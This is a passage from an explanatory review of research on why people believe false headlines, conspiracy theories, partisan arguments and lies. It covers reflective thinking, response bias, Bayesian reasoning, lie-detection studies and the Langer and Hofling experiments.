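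That matters because response bias, a general readiness to say "true", has a large effect on what people believe. Hubeny and colleagues used people's answers to half of the headlines to predict which false ones they would accept in the other half. For political falsehoods that suited the reader's own side, response bias was the best predictor, ahead of discrimination and partisan bias. Reflective people had no advantage in response bias, and none of the 15 traits in the study, including conscientiousness and intellectual humility, reliably predicted it across both topics.

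### Familiarity, age and education

Familiarity had by far the largest effect on response bias. If it changed only the cut-off, a person who accepts 20% of unfamiliar false headlines would accept about 57% of familiar ones. But only six of the experiments measured familiarity, by asking people whether they had seen the headline before. Someone may say yes because a story sounds plausible, in which case belief produces the feeling of familiarity.

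Experiments that control which headlines people have seen avoid this problem. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two of them, in which participants had already seen some of the headlines, either earlier in the session or a week before. As expected, repetition made people more inclined to answer "true", but it explained only about 2% of the variation in response bias. The figure of 1.03 is therefore probably an overestimate of the effect of a previous encounter alone.

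Like analytic people, older people judged better and doubted more, though their advantage in d′ was smaller. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually familiar with the internet.

Education adds little to predictions of how well people judge headlines once their analytic thinking is known. This is a narrower finding than the one reported in *Educated but easily fooled?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary for the public, which says that people with more education are just as likely to fall for misinformation as people with less. The model compares people with the same CRT score, so if schooling makes people more analytic and they judge headlines better as a result, that improvement appears in the model as an effect of analytic thinking. The finding gives the classical reasoning account some support, because it makes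 schooling an unlikely explanation for the link between the CRT and discrimination. General knowledge and ability remain possible explanations, because the model included no measure of either.

### Motivated reflection

Sultan and colleagues also found that whether news matched a person's politics affected response bias more in analytic people than in less analytic people. They call this effect motivated reflection, and the motivated reasoning account predicts it.

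The estimate was 0.16, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.24. Political fit shifted the cut-off by about 0.21 for a person one standard deviation below the average CRT score, and by about 0.37 for a person one standard deviation above it. This difference is large relative to the bias itself, but small compared with the difference in d′ between the same two people.

The institute's summary describes motivated reflection as reasoning that "works against" analytic people, which suggests that they believe more of their own side's falsehoods. The estimates don't support that. The next table shows how often each of the two readers would accept each kind of headline. It combines the effects on discrimination, doubt and partisan bias, leaving out those that could be due to chance.

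| Headline | Less analytic reader | More analytic reader |
|---|---|---|
| False, concordant | 40% | 24% |
| False, discordant | 32% | 14% |
| True, concordant | 73% | 79% |
| True, discordant | 65% | 67% |

More analytic readers accept far fewer false headlines that suit their side, as the classical account predicts and the motivated account does not. Motivated reflection shows mainly in the bottom two rows, where analytic thinking raises belief in true concordant headlines by 6 points but hardly changes belief in true discordant ones. Because of this bias, careful readers fail to recognise some true headlines that go against their side.

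Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes a similar pattern in other research. People on both sides showed partisan bias, even those who did well on a reasoning test, and the bias was stronger for real news than for fake news.

### Why Batailler and colleagues found none

Batailler and colleagues looked for motivated reflection in Pennycook and Rand's data and found no sign of it (p = .61). A small sample doesn't obviously explain this, because their result implies a correlation of about .01 between CRT scores and the size of a person's partisan bias, with an interval from roughly −.02 to .04, and even the top of that interval is tiny. Hubeny and colleagues found correlations of .11 for politics and −.12 for vaccines, neither significant.

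Differences in method may matter more. Batailler and colleagues calculated separate scores for each person from a handful of headlines, which makes the scores noisy and weakens any correlation with them. Sultan and colleagues analysed single answers but had to fill gaps in the data. Eight of the 31 experiments had no CRT scores, so they gave those participants the average score. More than half had no ratings of which party each headline favoured, so they had the language model GPT-4 rate all the headlines. It agreed with the researchers on 88% of a set they had already rated.

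Sultan and colleagues recommend caution because the effect is modest. They note that small studies could easily miss it, but some large ones have missed it too. Their earlier time-pressure experiment found a weaker effect, and only among people without a deadline.

The finding also doesn't show that motives are responsible. People who score well on the CRT may follow politics more closely and hold firmer beliefs about both parties. They would then find concordant stories more plausible even if they had no wish to defend their side, as the coherence account suggests. Nor can a correlation show that thinking increases the bias, and people's partisan bias didn't grow when Bago and colleagues gave them time to reconsider.

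### Lazy and biased

Pennycook and Rand called their first paper "Lazy, not biased". The pooled data support "lazy" if it means that less analytic people are worse at telling true from false. But "not biased" is wrong if bias means being readier to accept claims that suit one's own side, because people did this whatever their CRT score. If Sultan and colleagues are right about motivated reflection, the most analytic people were slightly more biased than the rest.

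Gawronski and colleagues treat discrimination ability and partisan bias as separate, so evidence that reflection improves discrimination doesn't rule out that partisan bias matters, or vice versa. Researchers have to measure whether discrimination ability and partisan bias are related.

In their first experiment, 185 Democrats and Republicans judged 60 political headlines. Those with a higher d′ showed slightly more bias, though the correlation (.14) was not quite significant, so the experiment gave no sign that good judgment protects people from bias. People who thought they were good at recognising made-up news were better at it (.27), but they were also more partisan (.25).

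The second experiment tested the effect of thinking. Of the 361 people who judged whether headlines were true, half had seven seconds to give their first reaction. The others were told to read carefully and think, with no time limit. Careful reading raised d′ by about 0.3 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on partisan bias. With about 180 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a change in bias as small as the one in the pooled data.

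This experiment also addresses a weakness in much of the earlier research, which usually showed false headlines with the name of a dubious website and true ones with the name of a respected outlet. Careful people might have done better because they paid more attention to the name. In the pooled data, d′ was 0.44 higher when experiments displayed the source. Gawronski and colleagues removed the sources, as did Hubeny and colleagues, and both still found that people who thought more or had higher CRT scores were better at telling true headlines from false ones.

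The separation also holds outside party politics. *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) reports three experiments with 961 Americans and Britons. Participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones varied with their attitudes to the vaccines. They also showed a strong bias towards claims with a particular slant, whether or not they were true.

### The classical side's answers

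Pennycook and Rand found that people were better at judging concordant news than discordant news, and took this as evidence against motivated reasoning. Later evidence for that advantage is mixed. Batailler and colleagues found a small advantage in the original surveys. In the pooled data it was 0.10, which could be due to chance, and Gawronski and colleagues found none in their first experiment. Still, this part of the classical case holds, because none of these studies found that people were clearly worse at judging concordant news.

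Pennycook and Rand also argued that truth matters more than politics, and the pooled data support this. Whether a headline was true changed people's answers by 1.19, about four times as much as whether it suited their politics. Even the less analytic reader in the table above accepts 65% of true discordant headlines and only 40% of false concordant ones.

But the comparison depends heavily on the headlines. In the political study by Hubeny and colleagues, average d′ was only 0.52, while c differed by 0.66 between concordant and discordant headlines, so a headline's politics affected judgments more than its truth did. People will appear to be mostly good judges when researchers use absurd falsehoods, but mostly biased when the falsehoods are plausible and strongly partisan. Neither result shows which problem is larger in ordinary life.

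Defenders of the classical account can also accept that partisan bias exists but deny that it comes from motivated reasoning. Sultan and colleagues note that stories favouring people's own party may simply be more familiar to them, since they see more of them. If so, repetition explains some of what looks like loyalty. Supporting the motivated account would then require evidence from experiments such as the one with Team Spain and Team Greece, in which the sides had no history.

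### American participants and chosen headlines

All 31 experiments were American, and the analysis left out independents. In a country with two large parties, most political stories help one and hurt the other, so political fit is easy to define. Political fit may work differently where there are several parties or where the government controls the news. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) compared how people in different countries judged claims about the war in Ukraine. People in countries with a freer press were better at judging pro-Russian claims. Their response bias also differed between pro-Russian and anti-Russian claims, in line with what the dominant media said.

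Even within the United States, results depended on where researchers recruited participants. People from Mechanical Turk had a d′ 0.60 higher than people from Lucid, a difference nearly as large as the one between more and less analytic people. Sultan and colleagues suggest that participants on the two sites may differ in how attentive and practiced they are.

The researchers also picked the headlines, usually taking false ones from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream outlets. Fact-checkers choose stories that have attracted attention, so the false headlines may not resemble the false claims people usually see. Response bias averaged close to zero across the 31 experiments but varied widely between them, with some groups leaning towards "true" and others towards "false". The choice of headlines could explain much of that variation.

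Almost all the experiments used equal numbers of true and false headlines, whereas most news that people see is true. Participants who notice that half the items are false have good reason to become suspicious, so their response bias may be different at home. If the two readers kept the same habits, and 50 of every 1,000 claims they met were false, the less analytic one would believe about 18 falsehoods and reject about 295 truths, while the more analytic one would believe about 9 and reject about 250. The more analytic reader would do better on both counts because of better discrimination, but would still reject far more truths than falsehoods.

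## Studies that vary plausibility and prior belief

A reader who rejects the story about a court removing a president must be comparing it with prior beliefs, such as a rough idea of what courts can do. How much thinking helps should then depend on what the reader already believes and how well the claim fits those beliefs. The headline surveys provide little evidence of this, because most of their false stories were also implausible. Research on conspiracy theories and climate change has done more to separate plausibility from truth, and people's beliefs from their political party.

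### Plausible and implausible conspiracy theories

Yelbuz, Madan and Alper (2022), in *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*, pooled 145 samples and found a correlation of −.189 between reflective thinking and belief in conspiracy theories, with an interval from −.206 to −.172. The link was strongest (−.22) when researchers used tests such as the CRT and asked about specific theories, and weakest (−.15) when people described their own thinking style. Selective publication doesn't seem to explain the link, because unpublished studies gave similar results and small studies tended to find weaker links than large ones, the opposite of what selective publication usually produces.

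A correlation of −.189 accounts for under 4% of the differences in belief. Yelbuz and colleagues conclude that reflective thinking can protect people from conspiracy theories, but they left out experiments because they found only six.

Nearly all of this research used theories that are false or far-fetched, though some conspiracies are real. In the 1960s, American activists suspected the government of infiltrating and undermining their movements, and documents stolen from an FBI office later showed they were right. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, point out that a questionnaire full of far-fetched theories can't show whether unreflective people are especially inclined to suspect plots or believe far-fetched statements of any kind.

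Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff (2024) tested this in *Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory Doesn't Mean They're Not Out to Get You*, using invented theories that nobody could have heard before. Dolan (2024) describes the procedure in *The divergent psychology of plausible versus implausible conspiracy theories*. First, 122 German students rated eleven theories, and the researchers kept the three that seemed most plausible and three that seemed implausible. In one plausible theory, a media mogul and an investment banker manipulate the stock market through insider trading and false rumours. In one implausible theory, the unpopular government of a fictional country stages a terrorist attack on a train station before an election.

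Another 271 people then rated how likely each theory was and took a version of the CRT. People with lower CRT scores found the implausible theories more likely, as did people who saw depth in pseudo-profound sentences. Neither measure was related to ratings of the plausible theories, but with a sample this size a correlation has a margin of error of about .12, so the researchers could have missed a weak link. The study also used only three theories of each kind, and the two sets may have differed in ways other than plausibility. For example, a government that attacks its own citizens is more shocking than a banker who breaks the law, and perhaps careful people are slower to believe shocking accusations.

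The second study dealt with this problem by varying the evidence for a theory. The 292 participants read about a fictitious event and several possible explanations, including a conspiracy. They rated the explanations, received more information, and rated them again. For some participants the new information supported the conspiracy, and for others it supported an innocent explanation, so the same theory could end up plausible or implausible.

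People who rated pseudo-profound sentences highly, or who described themselves as less rational thinkers, were more likely to keep believing in the conspiracy when the evidence pointed to the innocent explanation. When the evidence supported the conspiracy, neither measure was related to belief in it. A theory's content can't explain this difference. Imhoff and Bertlich suggest that the well-known link between poor reasoning and conspiracy beliefs may exist only because researchers have asked about implausible theories.

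### Conspiracies that really happened

Plausible theories can still be false, so these results don't show whether reflective people recognise real conspiracies. Robson, Martire and colleagues (2026), in *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, asked people about 16 unverified conspiracy theories and 16 verified conspiracies (ones now part of the official record, as Watergate is). They scored how well each person told the two apart as the chance of rating a randomly chosen verified conspiracy above a randomly chosen unverified one, so guessing would score .50.

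The table shows how these measures correlated with CRT scores in their three studies.

| Study | Belief in unverified conspiracies | Belief in verified conspiracies | Telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (247 people) | −.22 | −.03 | .25 |
| Second (663) | −.19 | .01 | .28 |
| Third (343) | −.29 | .04 | .34 |

Reflective people doubted the unverified theories more but believed in the real conspiracies about as much as anyone else. The average correlation between reflection and belief in real conspiracies was .01, and with a total of 1,253 people, any true correlation is probably weaker than about .07. Most participants were poor at telling the two kinds apart, with average scores between .58 and .63. The public may not be as poor at this, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people who believed far-fetched claims.

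Robson and colleagues also looked at people who rejected nearly everything, including the real conspiracies. In the second study, these sceptics got 3.8 of the seven CRT questions right on average, hardly more than the 3.7 of people who believed nearly everything. People who could tell the real conspiracies from the rest averaged 4.8. In the third study, the sceptics did better than the believers (4.5 compared with 3.8), but this lead disappeared when the researchers accounted for the sceptics' slightly better ability to tell the conspiracies apart.

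These studies also measured general knowledge, using simple factual statements such as "spiders have six legs". When the researchers put all their predictors into one model, general knowledge predicted how well people told the two kinds apart in every study (coefficients of .19, .21 and .25), as did a test of scientific reasoning. The coefficients for the CRT were only .08, .06 and .08, and none was statistically significant. These three small positive results suggest that reflection contributes something of its own, but much of its apparent advantage seems to come from what reflective people know and how well they judge evidence.

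People who believe implausible claims may not be hasty thinkers. *Thinking false and slow* reports on 664 people, some of whom endorsed such claims. The endorsers did worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test but took significantly longer over it, and tempting wrong answers made up no larger a share of their mistakes than of other people's. They seem to have made an effort and still gone wrong, so telling them to slow down might not help much.

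### The coherence account

According to the coherence account, careful thinkers judge a claim by how well it fits what they already believe. Deliberation gives them time to recall those beliefs and compare the claim with them. It should therefore improve the judgments of people whose beliefs about the subject are accurate and worsen the judgments of people whose beliefs are wrong. It should make little difference to people with no relevant beliefs, which may be why explaining nonsense about quantum fields didn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

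The account can also explain why thinking helps on average in many headline experiments. Most adults know roughly how courts and elections work, so a claim that fits their beliefs is more likely to be true.

The best test is to change how much people think while measuring what they believed beforehand. Bago, Rand and Pennycook did this in two experiments on conspiracy theories, with 1,028 and 1,000 people. As in their experiment with news headlines, they gave some people a deadline and a dot pattern to remember, and gave others no time limit. The deadlines were longer this time because there was more to read. Participants first rated two general statements, including one that a small group secretly manipulates world events. They then judged explanations of real events.

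Each event had three versions. For the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the official version described a blowout of gas and mud. The conspiratorial version blamed environmental terrorists who wanted to stop offshore drilling. The third version, which the researchers call a refutation, offered no theory but cast doubt on the official account, for example by claiming that people had sold large amounts of BP stock days before the explosion.

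The first experiment used theories about famous subjects, such as the moon landings and the death of Princess Diana. Time to think made no detectable difference to how well people separated the official versions from the conspiratorial ones (0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.18). The second experiment used less familiar theories, like the one about the oil rig, and time to think improved people's ability to separate the two by 0.16 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.26).

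The two results are close enough that the difference could be chance. If it is real, one explanation is that people made up their minds about the moon landings years ago, so their quick answers already reflect what they believe. The second experiment also had a stricter procedure, in which people read the background at their own pace and then had only about 15 seconds for the explanation. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* also compares each hurried person's first and second answers, and there the improvement appeared in the first experiment but not the second, which further weakens the contrast.

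The effect in the second experiment depended on how conspiracy-minded people were to begin with. The table divides them into quarters.

| Conspiracy mindset | Effect of thinking on telling official from conspiratorial versions |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.50 (0.15 to 0.84) |
| Second quarter | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Third quarter | −0.01 (−0.14 to 0.11) |
| Highest quarter | 0.38 (0.05 to 0.70) |

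The first three rows fit the coherence account. People who distrust conspiracy theories have a reason to reject a new one once they think about it, and people in the middle have no strong belief that a new one would fit or contradict. But the account predicts that thinking makes the most conspiracy-minded people do worse, and they did better. The researchers did this analysis only after seeing the data, and the intervals for the outer quarters are wide, so the result needs a replication. It may also matter that a belief in secret plots is very general, since a person can suspect that a small group runs the world and still find it unlikely that environmentalists blew up an oil rig.

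In both experiments, thinking had no detectable effect on how well people separated official versions from refutations. A refutation may be harder to reject because it consists of what look like facts. Thinking is little help to a reader who doesn't know whether anyone really sold BP stock or how unusual that would be.

### Arguments about climate change

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, found much clearer support for the coherence account. Climate change is one of the motivated account's main examples, but party and belief in climate change correlated at only .34 and .44 in these experiments, and most Republicans accepted that human activity changes the climate. Republicans who accept climate change are useful for testing the accounts because their party and their beliefs would influence them in opposite directions.

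The two experiments had 1,007 and 1,266 participants. Each person read three arguments for human-caused climate change and three against it, taken from a website that collects arguments on both sides of public debates. One argument against it was that twentieth-century warming was within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. None of the arguments mentioned politics. People rated their agreement with each argument from 0 to 100, either with no time limit or within 28 seconds while remembering a dot pattern.

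The table shows what each account predicts when Republicans have time to think about arguments against human-caused climate change, and how much their agreement changed in the two experiments.

| Republicans who | Classical | Motivated | Coherence | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept human-caused climate change | Agree less | Agree more | Agree less | −6.2 and −5.9 |
| Reject it | Agree less | Agree more | Agree more | +14.3 and +13.8 |

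Only the coherence account correctly predicts both rows. The same pattern held across all participants. When they had time to think, people who accepted climate change agreed less with these arguments (by about 8 points in both experiments), and people who rejected it agreed more (by 13 and 10 points).

Statistical models that included both party and belief produced the same result. When people could think, the effect of their beliefs on their ratings grew by 16 points in the first experiment and 14 in the second, while the effect of party changed by only about 1 point in each, in opposite directions. The p-values for the changes in the party effect imply margins of error of about 7 and 9 points, so thinking could have made people somewhat more partisan without the researchers detecting it. Overall, Republicans leaned towards the arguments against climate change even when the model allowed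 for their beliefs, and that preference seems to be present in people's first reactions.

Agreement with arguments in favour of climate change stayed about the same in both groups, which none of the accounts predicted. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had heard these arguments so often that they already knew what they thought of them. A separate group of 4,733 people rated the arguments in favour as more familiar (53 out of 100, compared with 42). Thinking increased the influence of people's beliefs more when an argument was less familiar.

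As in the headline experiment, the deadline was about the average reading time, so unfinished reading may partly explain the main result. Hurried readers who didn't realise which side an argument was on would give ratings that had little to do with their beliefs. Ratings of the arguments in favour didn't change, but this only partly counts against that explanation, because readers can recognise a familiar argument from its first few lines.

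Across all participants, having time to think moved ratings about 5 points towards the scientific side, because most participants already accepted climate change. Thinking moved the roughly 15% who rejected it further from the truth. The average alone would have seemed to support the classical account, but in a population where most people rejected climate change, the same process would presumably have made the average judgment worse.

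### Why careful people can disagree more

It may seem that people who read the same argument and end up further apart can't both be reasoning well. In fact they can, as Bayes' theorem shows. The theorem gives the correct way to combine new evidence with what one already believed:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an unfamiliar website says that recent warming is natural. There is a 50% chance that its authors know the subject and are right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are guessing and are right half the time. If the warming is natural, the probability that they would say so is half of 90% plus half of 50%, or 70%. If it isn't, the probability is half of 10% plus half of 50%, or 30%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 70 to 30, or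 about 2.3.

Ellen, who has read a lot of climate science, thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the warming was natural. Frank, who has read different things, thought the chance was 80%. If they are in a hurry and judge the article only by what it says, as though they had no prior opinion, both will give its claim a 70% chance of being true. If they stop to think and apply the theorem, their answers will be very different.

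| Reader | Belief before reading | Hurried judgment | Considered judgment | Trust in the website afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | 10% | 70% | 21% | 26% |
| Frank | 80% | 70% | 90% | 60% |

Thinking took Ellen and Frank from complete agreement to a 69-point gap, although neither made a mistake or favoured a side. Both treated the article as evidence for its claim and now consider the claim more likely than before. People's ratings of an argument can therefore diverge even when the argument shifts their beliefs in the same direction.

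Ellen and Frank both started with 50% trust in the website, and now their trust differs too. Ellen thinks the website has probably just published something false, so its authors seem less likely to know the subject. Frank thinks the claim is probably true, so he will give the site more weight than Ellen does the next time they read it. After enough articles from different websites, each may trust only sources that the other distrusts, though both have followed the rules perfectly. If Frank was wrong about the climate to begin with, good reasoning will not correct his view unless he meets better evidence from someone he trusts.

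Some evidence suggests that reflective people do reason more like this. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) studied how people revise political beliefs and found that more reflective participants changed their minds less in response to unreliable evidence. *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* reports that these participants' revisions were also closer to what they should be under Bayes' theorem, because they gave more weight to their prior beliefs. Reluctance to change one's mind is often correct when the evidence is unreliable, even though it can look like stubbornness.

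This doesn't prove that people in the climate experiments were reasoning fairly. Someone who wanted to keep rejecting climate change, and used the extra time to find excuses, would give the same ratings as Frank. Bago and colleagues accept this but prefer the simpler explanation that people were trying to be accurate. They also argue that people protecting their beliefs should defend familiar ones most strongly, whereas thinking mattered most for unfamiliar arguments. This is suggestive at best, because people may already have answers to familiar arguments and not need time to think of them.

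### Motivated numeracy

Kahan's own definition of politically motivated reasoning, which Bago and colleagues quote, uses the same theorem. Under this definition, people can start from different beliefs, but the weight they give to evidence shouldn't depend on whether that evidence suits their group. A fair test would therefore give people evidence whose meaning doesn't depend on their opinions.

In an experiment published in 2017 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary skin cream trial and asked whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't.

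| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream did harm. It is easy to conclude that the cream works, because 223, the number of users who got better, is by far the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

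People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't. Among the less numerate, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers selectively, to protect the beliefs of their group.

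Asking people what a study's numbers show is a better test of bias than asking how much they agree with an argument, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a study is right but not about what its numbers show. Still, numerate people could look more partisan on this test because of their expectations alone, without any loyalty to a group. A person who expects gun bans to reduce crime, and whose first glance at the table seems to confirm it, has little reason to check the arithmetic. If the first glance suggests the opposite, the surprise may prompt a second look, but only a numerate person can then find the right answer.

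The finding has also not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in a large preregistered study, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested the idea in a large sample chosen to represent American adults. Neither study confirmed that partisan bias grows with numerical skill. The original difference between 45 and 25 points may have been partly luck, because differences between subgroups are much harder to estimate precisely than an overall effect.

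The correlations in which reflective people seem more partisan, such as the motivated reflection in the pooled headline data, still need explaining. According to Bago and colleagues, earlier research on climate change found a similar pattern, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's prior beliefs. Reflective people still relied more on those beliefs. None of the headline analyses has made that correction, which would require asking people what they think of the politicians and events in the stories before showing them the headlines.

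## Lies, phishing and false pretexts

People who invent headlines write them for anyone who will click, but someone who wants a password, a dose of a drug or a place at the front of a queue has to persuade a particular person, and usually gives that person a reason. A false reason, purpose or credential is a pretext. A newspaper reader can compare a story about a court with what they know about courts, whereas someone who answers the telephone may know nothing about the caller. The person answering can sometimes ring back or ask a colleague, however, which participants in headline experiments could not do.

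### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements, each by a different stranger and about 52 seconds long. Usually half of the statements were lies. Most participants watched recordings with sound, and none had lie detectors or training.

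The average accuracy was 54.0%, where guessing would give 50%. People believed 61.3% of the true statements and 52.4% of the lies. The same rough calculation that gave a discrimination ability (d′) of 0.93 for the pooled headlines gives only 0.23 here:

d′ = 0.288 − 0.061 = 0.23

c = −½ (0.288 + 0.061) = −0.17

The negative response bias (c) means people tended to believe what they heard. Groups that caught more lies also disbelieved more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −.53). Like Anna and Ben, the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were.

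People also barely vary in their ability to detect lies, according to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011). If nearly everyone is about equally bad at this, analytic thinkers can't be much better at it than the rest.

One possible reason for the poor results is that people look for the wrong signs. Bond and DePaulo describe a widespread stereotype that liars fidget and avoid eye contact because they are ashamed and afraid of exposure. But most lies are small, and people feel little shame in telling them. Honest people can also look nervous when they badly need to be believed, and the pooled studies found that speakers seemed more deceptive when they had a motive to be believed.

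The other possibility is that liars give few reliable signs. Hartwig and Bond compared the two explanations and concluded that weak signs are the main problem. If so, an observer who studies a stranger's face for longer will still find little evidence of whether the stranger is lying.

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues in his truth-default theory that people don't usually look for signs of lying, because they presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct, since most people are honest most of the time, but it leaves people open to an occasional lie.

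A hypothetical example shows why this can be sensible. Suppose that 5 of every 100 statements a person hears are lies. Someone who believes everything will be wrong 5 times. Someone who judges each statement as accurately as the people in the pooled studies will catch two or three of the lies but disbelieve about 37 of the 95 true statements, making about 39 mistakes in total.

### Whether thinking helps to catch a liar

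Some experiments on lies seem to show the opposite of the headline experiments, in which people with too little time made worse judgments. Albrechtsen's *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?* reports two studies. In the first, some participants watched a whole three-minute statement and others saw only three five-second clips from it. In the second, some did another task while they watched, some only watched, and some had to give reasons for their judgments. Albrechtsen concluded that people detect lies more accurately when they rely on intuition. Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa (2009) also reported an advantage for intuition.

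In five experiments reported in *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (2013), people who were prevented from deliberating before they answered detected lies better than both people who were encouraged to deliberate and people who answered immediately. The advantage over immediate answers is hard to reconcile with the view that first impressions are best. The paper attributes the better performance to unconscious processing during the delay before answering.

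This result has not held up well. Moi and Shanks (*Can Lies Be Detected Unconsciously?*, 2015) tried to repeat it in two experiments and found no significant difference between people who answered immediately, deliberated or did something else first. Chance can easily produce findings like the original one when accuracy is close to 50%. Bond and DePaulo estimated that chance differences between participants accounted for about 45% of the variance in average accuracy between studies. The choice of speakers can add to this variation, because a study with few speakers may happen to include some unusually bad liars.

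Deliberation could still plausibly make people worse at spotting lies, because someone who has to justify a judgment needs a reason to give, and the stereotype that liars fidget provides one. But the experiments are too weak to show that people should trust their instincts about liars, and they also provide no sign that thinking helps.

Analytic thinking might be more useful for detecting lies if people had better evidence to think about. People in the pooled studies judged lies more accurately when they could hear them than when they could only see the speaker, so the words seem to be more informative than the face. But the judge was the person the speaker was talking to in only about 9% of the groups. The other judges couldn't ask questions, and the studies excluded anyone who already knew the speaker. An employer who suspects that an applicant is lying about a degree can check the university's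 records instead of watching for fidgeting.

### An empty reason at the copying machine

People who think about the reason given for a request may notice when it is a poor one. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people notice. An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and as large if the experimenter had more.

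| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large | 24% agreed (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script, agreeing to the favour because they were given a reason and paying no attention to what it was. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference to whether people agreed. Langer and colleagues suggest that people thought about the request once agreeing would inconvenience them.

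When the favour was large, 19 of the 25 people who heard the empty reason refused. Popular accounts often leave out this result, shown in the second row. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) quotes one such account, in which Daniel Kahneman wrote that people accepted almost any statement that had the form of an explanation.

The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect of the empty reason is a difference of only five people. Gelman puts the difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 60 points. The claim that the empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones requires comparing the effects in the two rows. That comparison has a standard error of 19 points, and the data are compatible with the effects being the same. The main statistical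 test for small favours combined the empty and real reasons, so it didn't test the empty reason separately.

The experiment had other weaknesses. The man who ran half the sessions knew what the team hoped to find. The size of the favour also depended partly on how much each person had to copy, so the people in the two rows may have differed in other ways. Someone with forty pages to copy might let a stranger with five go first out of courtesy.

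Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, found that people at copying machines did pay attention to reasons. In the first of four studies, which had 82 participants, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter said "because I feel really sick". Two further studies, with 42 and 96 participants, failed to reproduce Langer and colleagues' original result. Requests with a selfish reason succeeded less often than those used in the original experiment, though a person who reacted only to the word "because" would have treated them alike. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a claim that is hard to dispute but much weaker than the one that made their experiment famous.

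In a later study, researchers in Finland sent teenagers text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Some messages began with a reason, "Because your participation is precious", and others gave none. According to Irrational Labs, a behavioural science consultancy, the reason made no reliable difference to how long the teenagers wore the monitor. They were already taking part in the study, so this isn't a close test of what happens when a stranger asks for a favour.

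Langer and colleagues also tested whether people respond to the form of a written request. They mailed a pointless five-question survey, with no letterhead and no stated purpose, to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people chosen at random from the telephone directory. Some cover letters had a form the researchers considered normal, such as a polite request with a signature, and others had an odd one, such as a demand with a signature. Among the doctors, 55% returned the survey when the letter looked normal and 32% when it looked odd. Among the people from the directory, 20% returned it when the letter looked normal and 37% when it looked odd. The researchers suggested that the second group was used to a different kind of letter. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and each percentage is based on only about 20 people.

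Even if the original copying-machine result is real, the people who agreed to a small favour hardly made a mistake. They lost a minute or two, which may be less trouble than working out whether the stranger's reason was a good one. The result for large favours is more relevant to deception. Giving a real reason seemed to help the stranger get a large favour, though the evidence was weak, and the people asked could not tell whether the stranger was really in a rush. Thinking about a reason can reveal that it is empty, but a liar can just as easily give a sensible one.

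### Orders from an unknown doctor

Hofling and colleagues (1966) studied a caller who, unlike the stranger at the copying machine, claimed to have authority, and the stakes seemed much higher. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. He asked each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. The drug was actually a harmless sugar pill, and an observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

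All but one of the nurses set out to give the drug, and only one asked who Dr Smith was. They had four reasons to refuse: they didn't know the doctor, hospital rules did not allow them to take such orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's list, and the dose was twice the maximum on the box.

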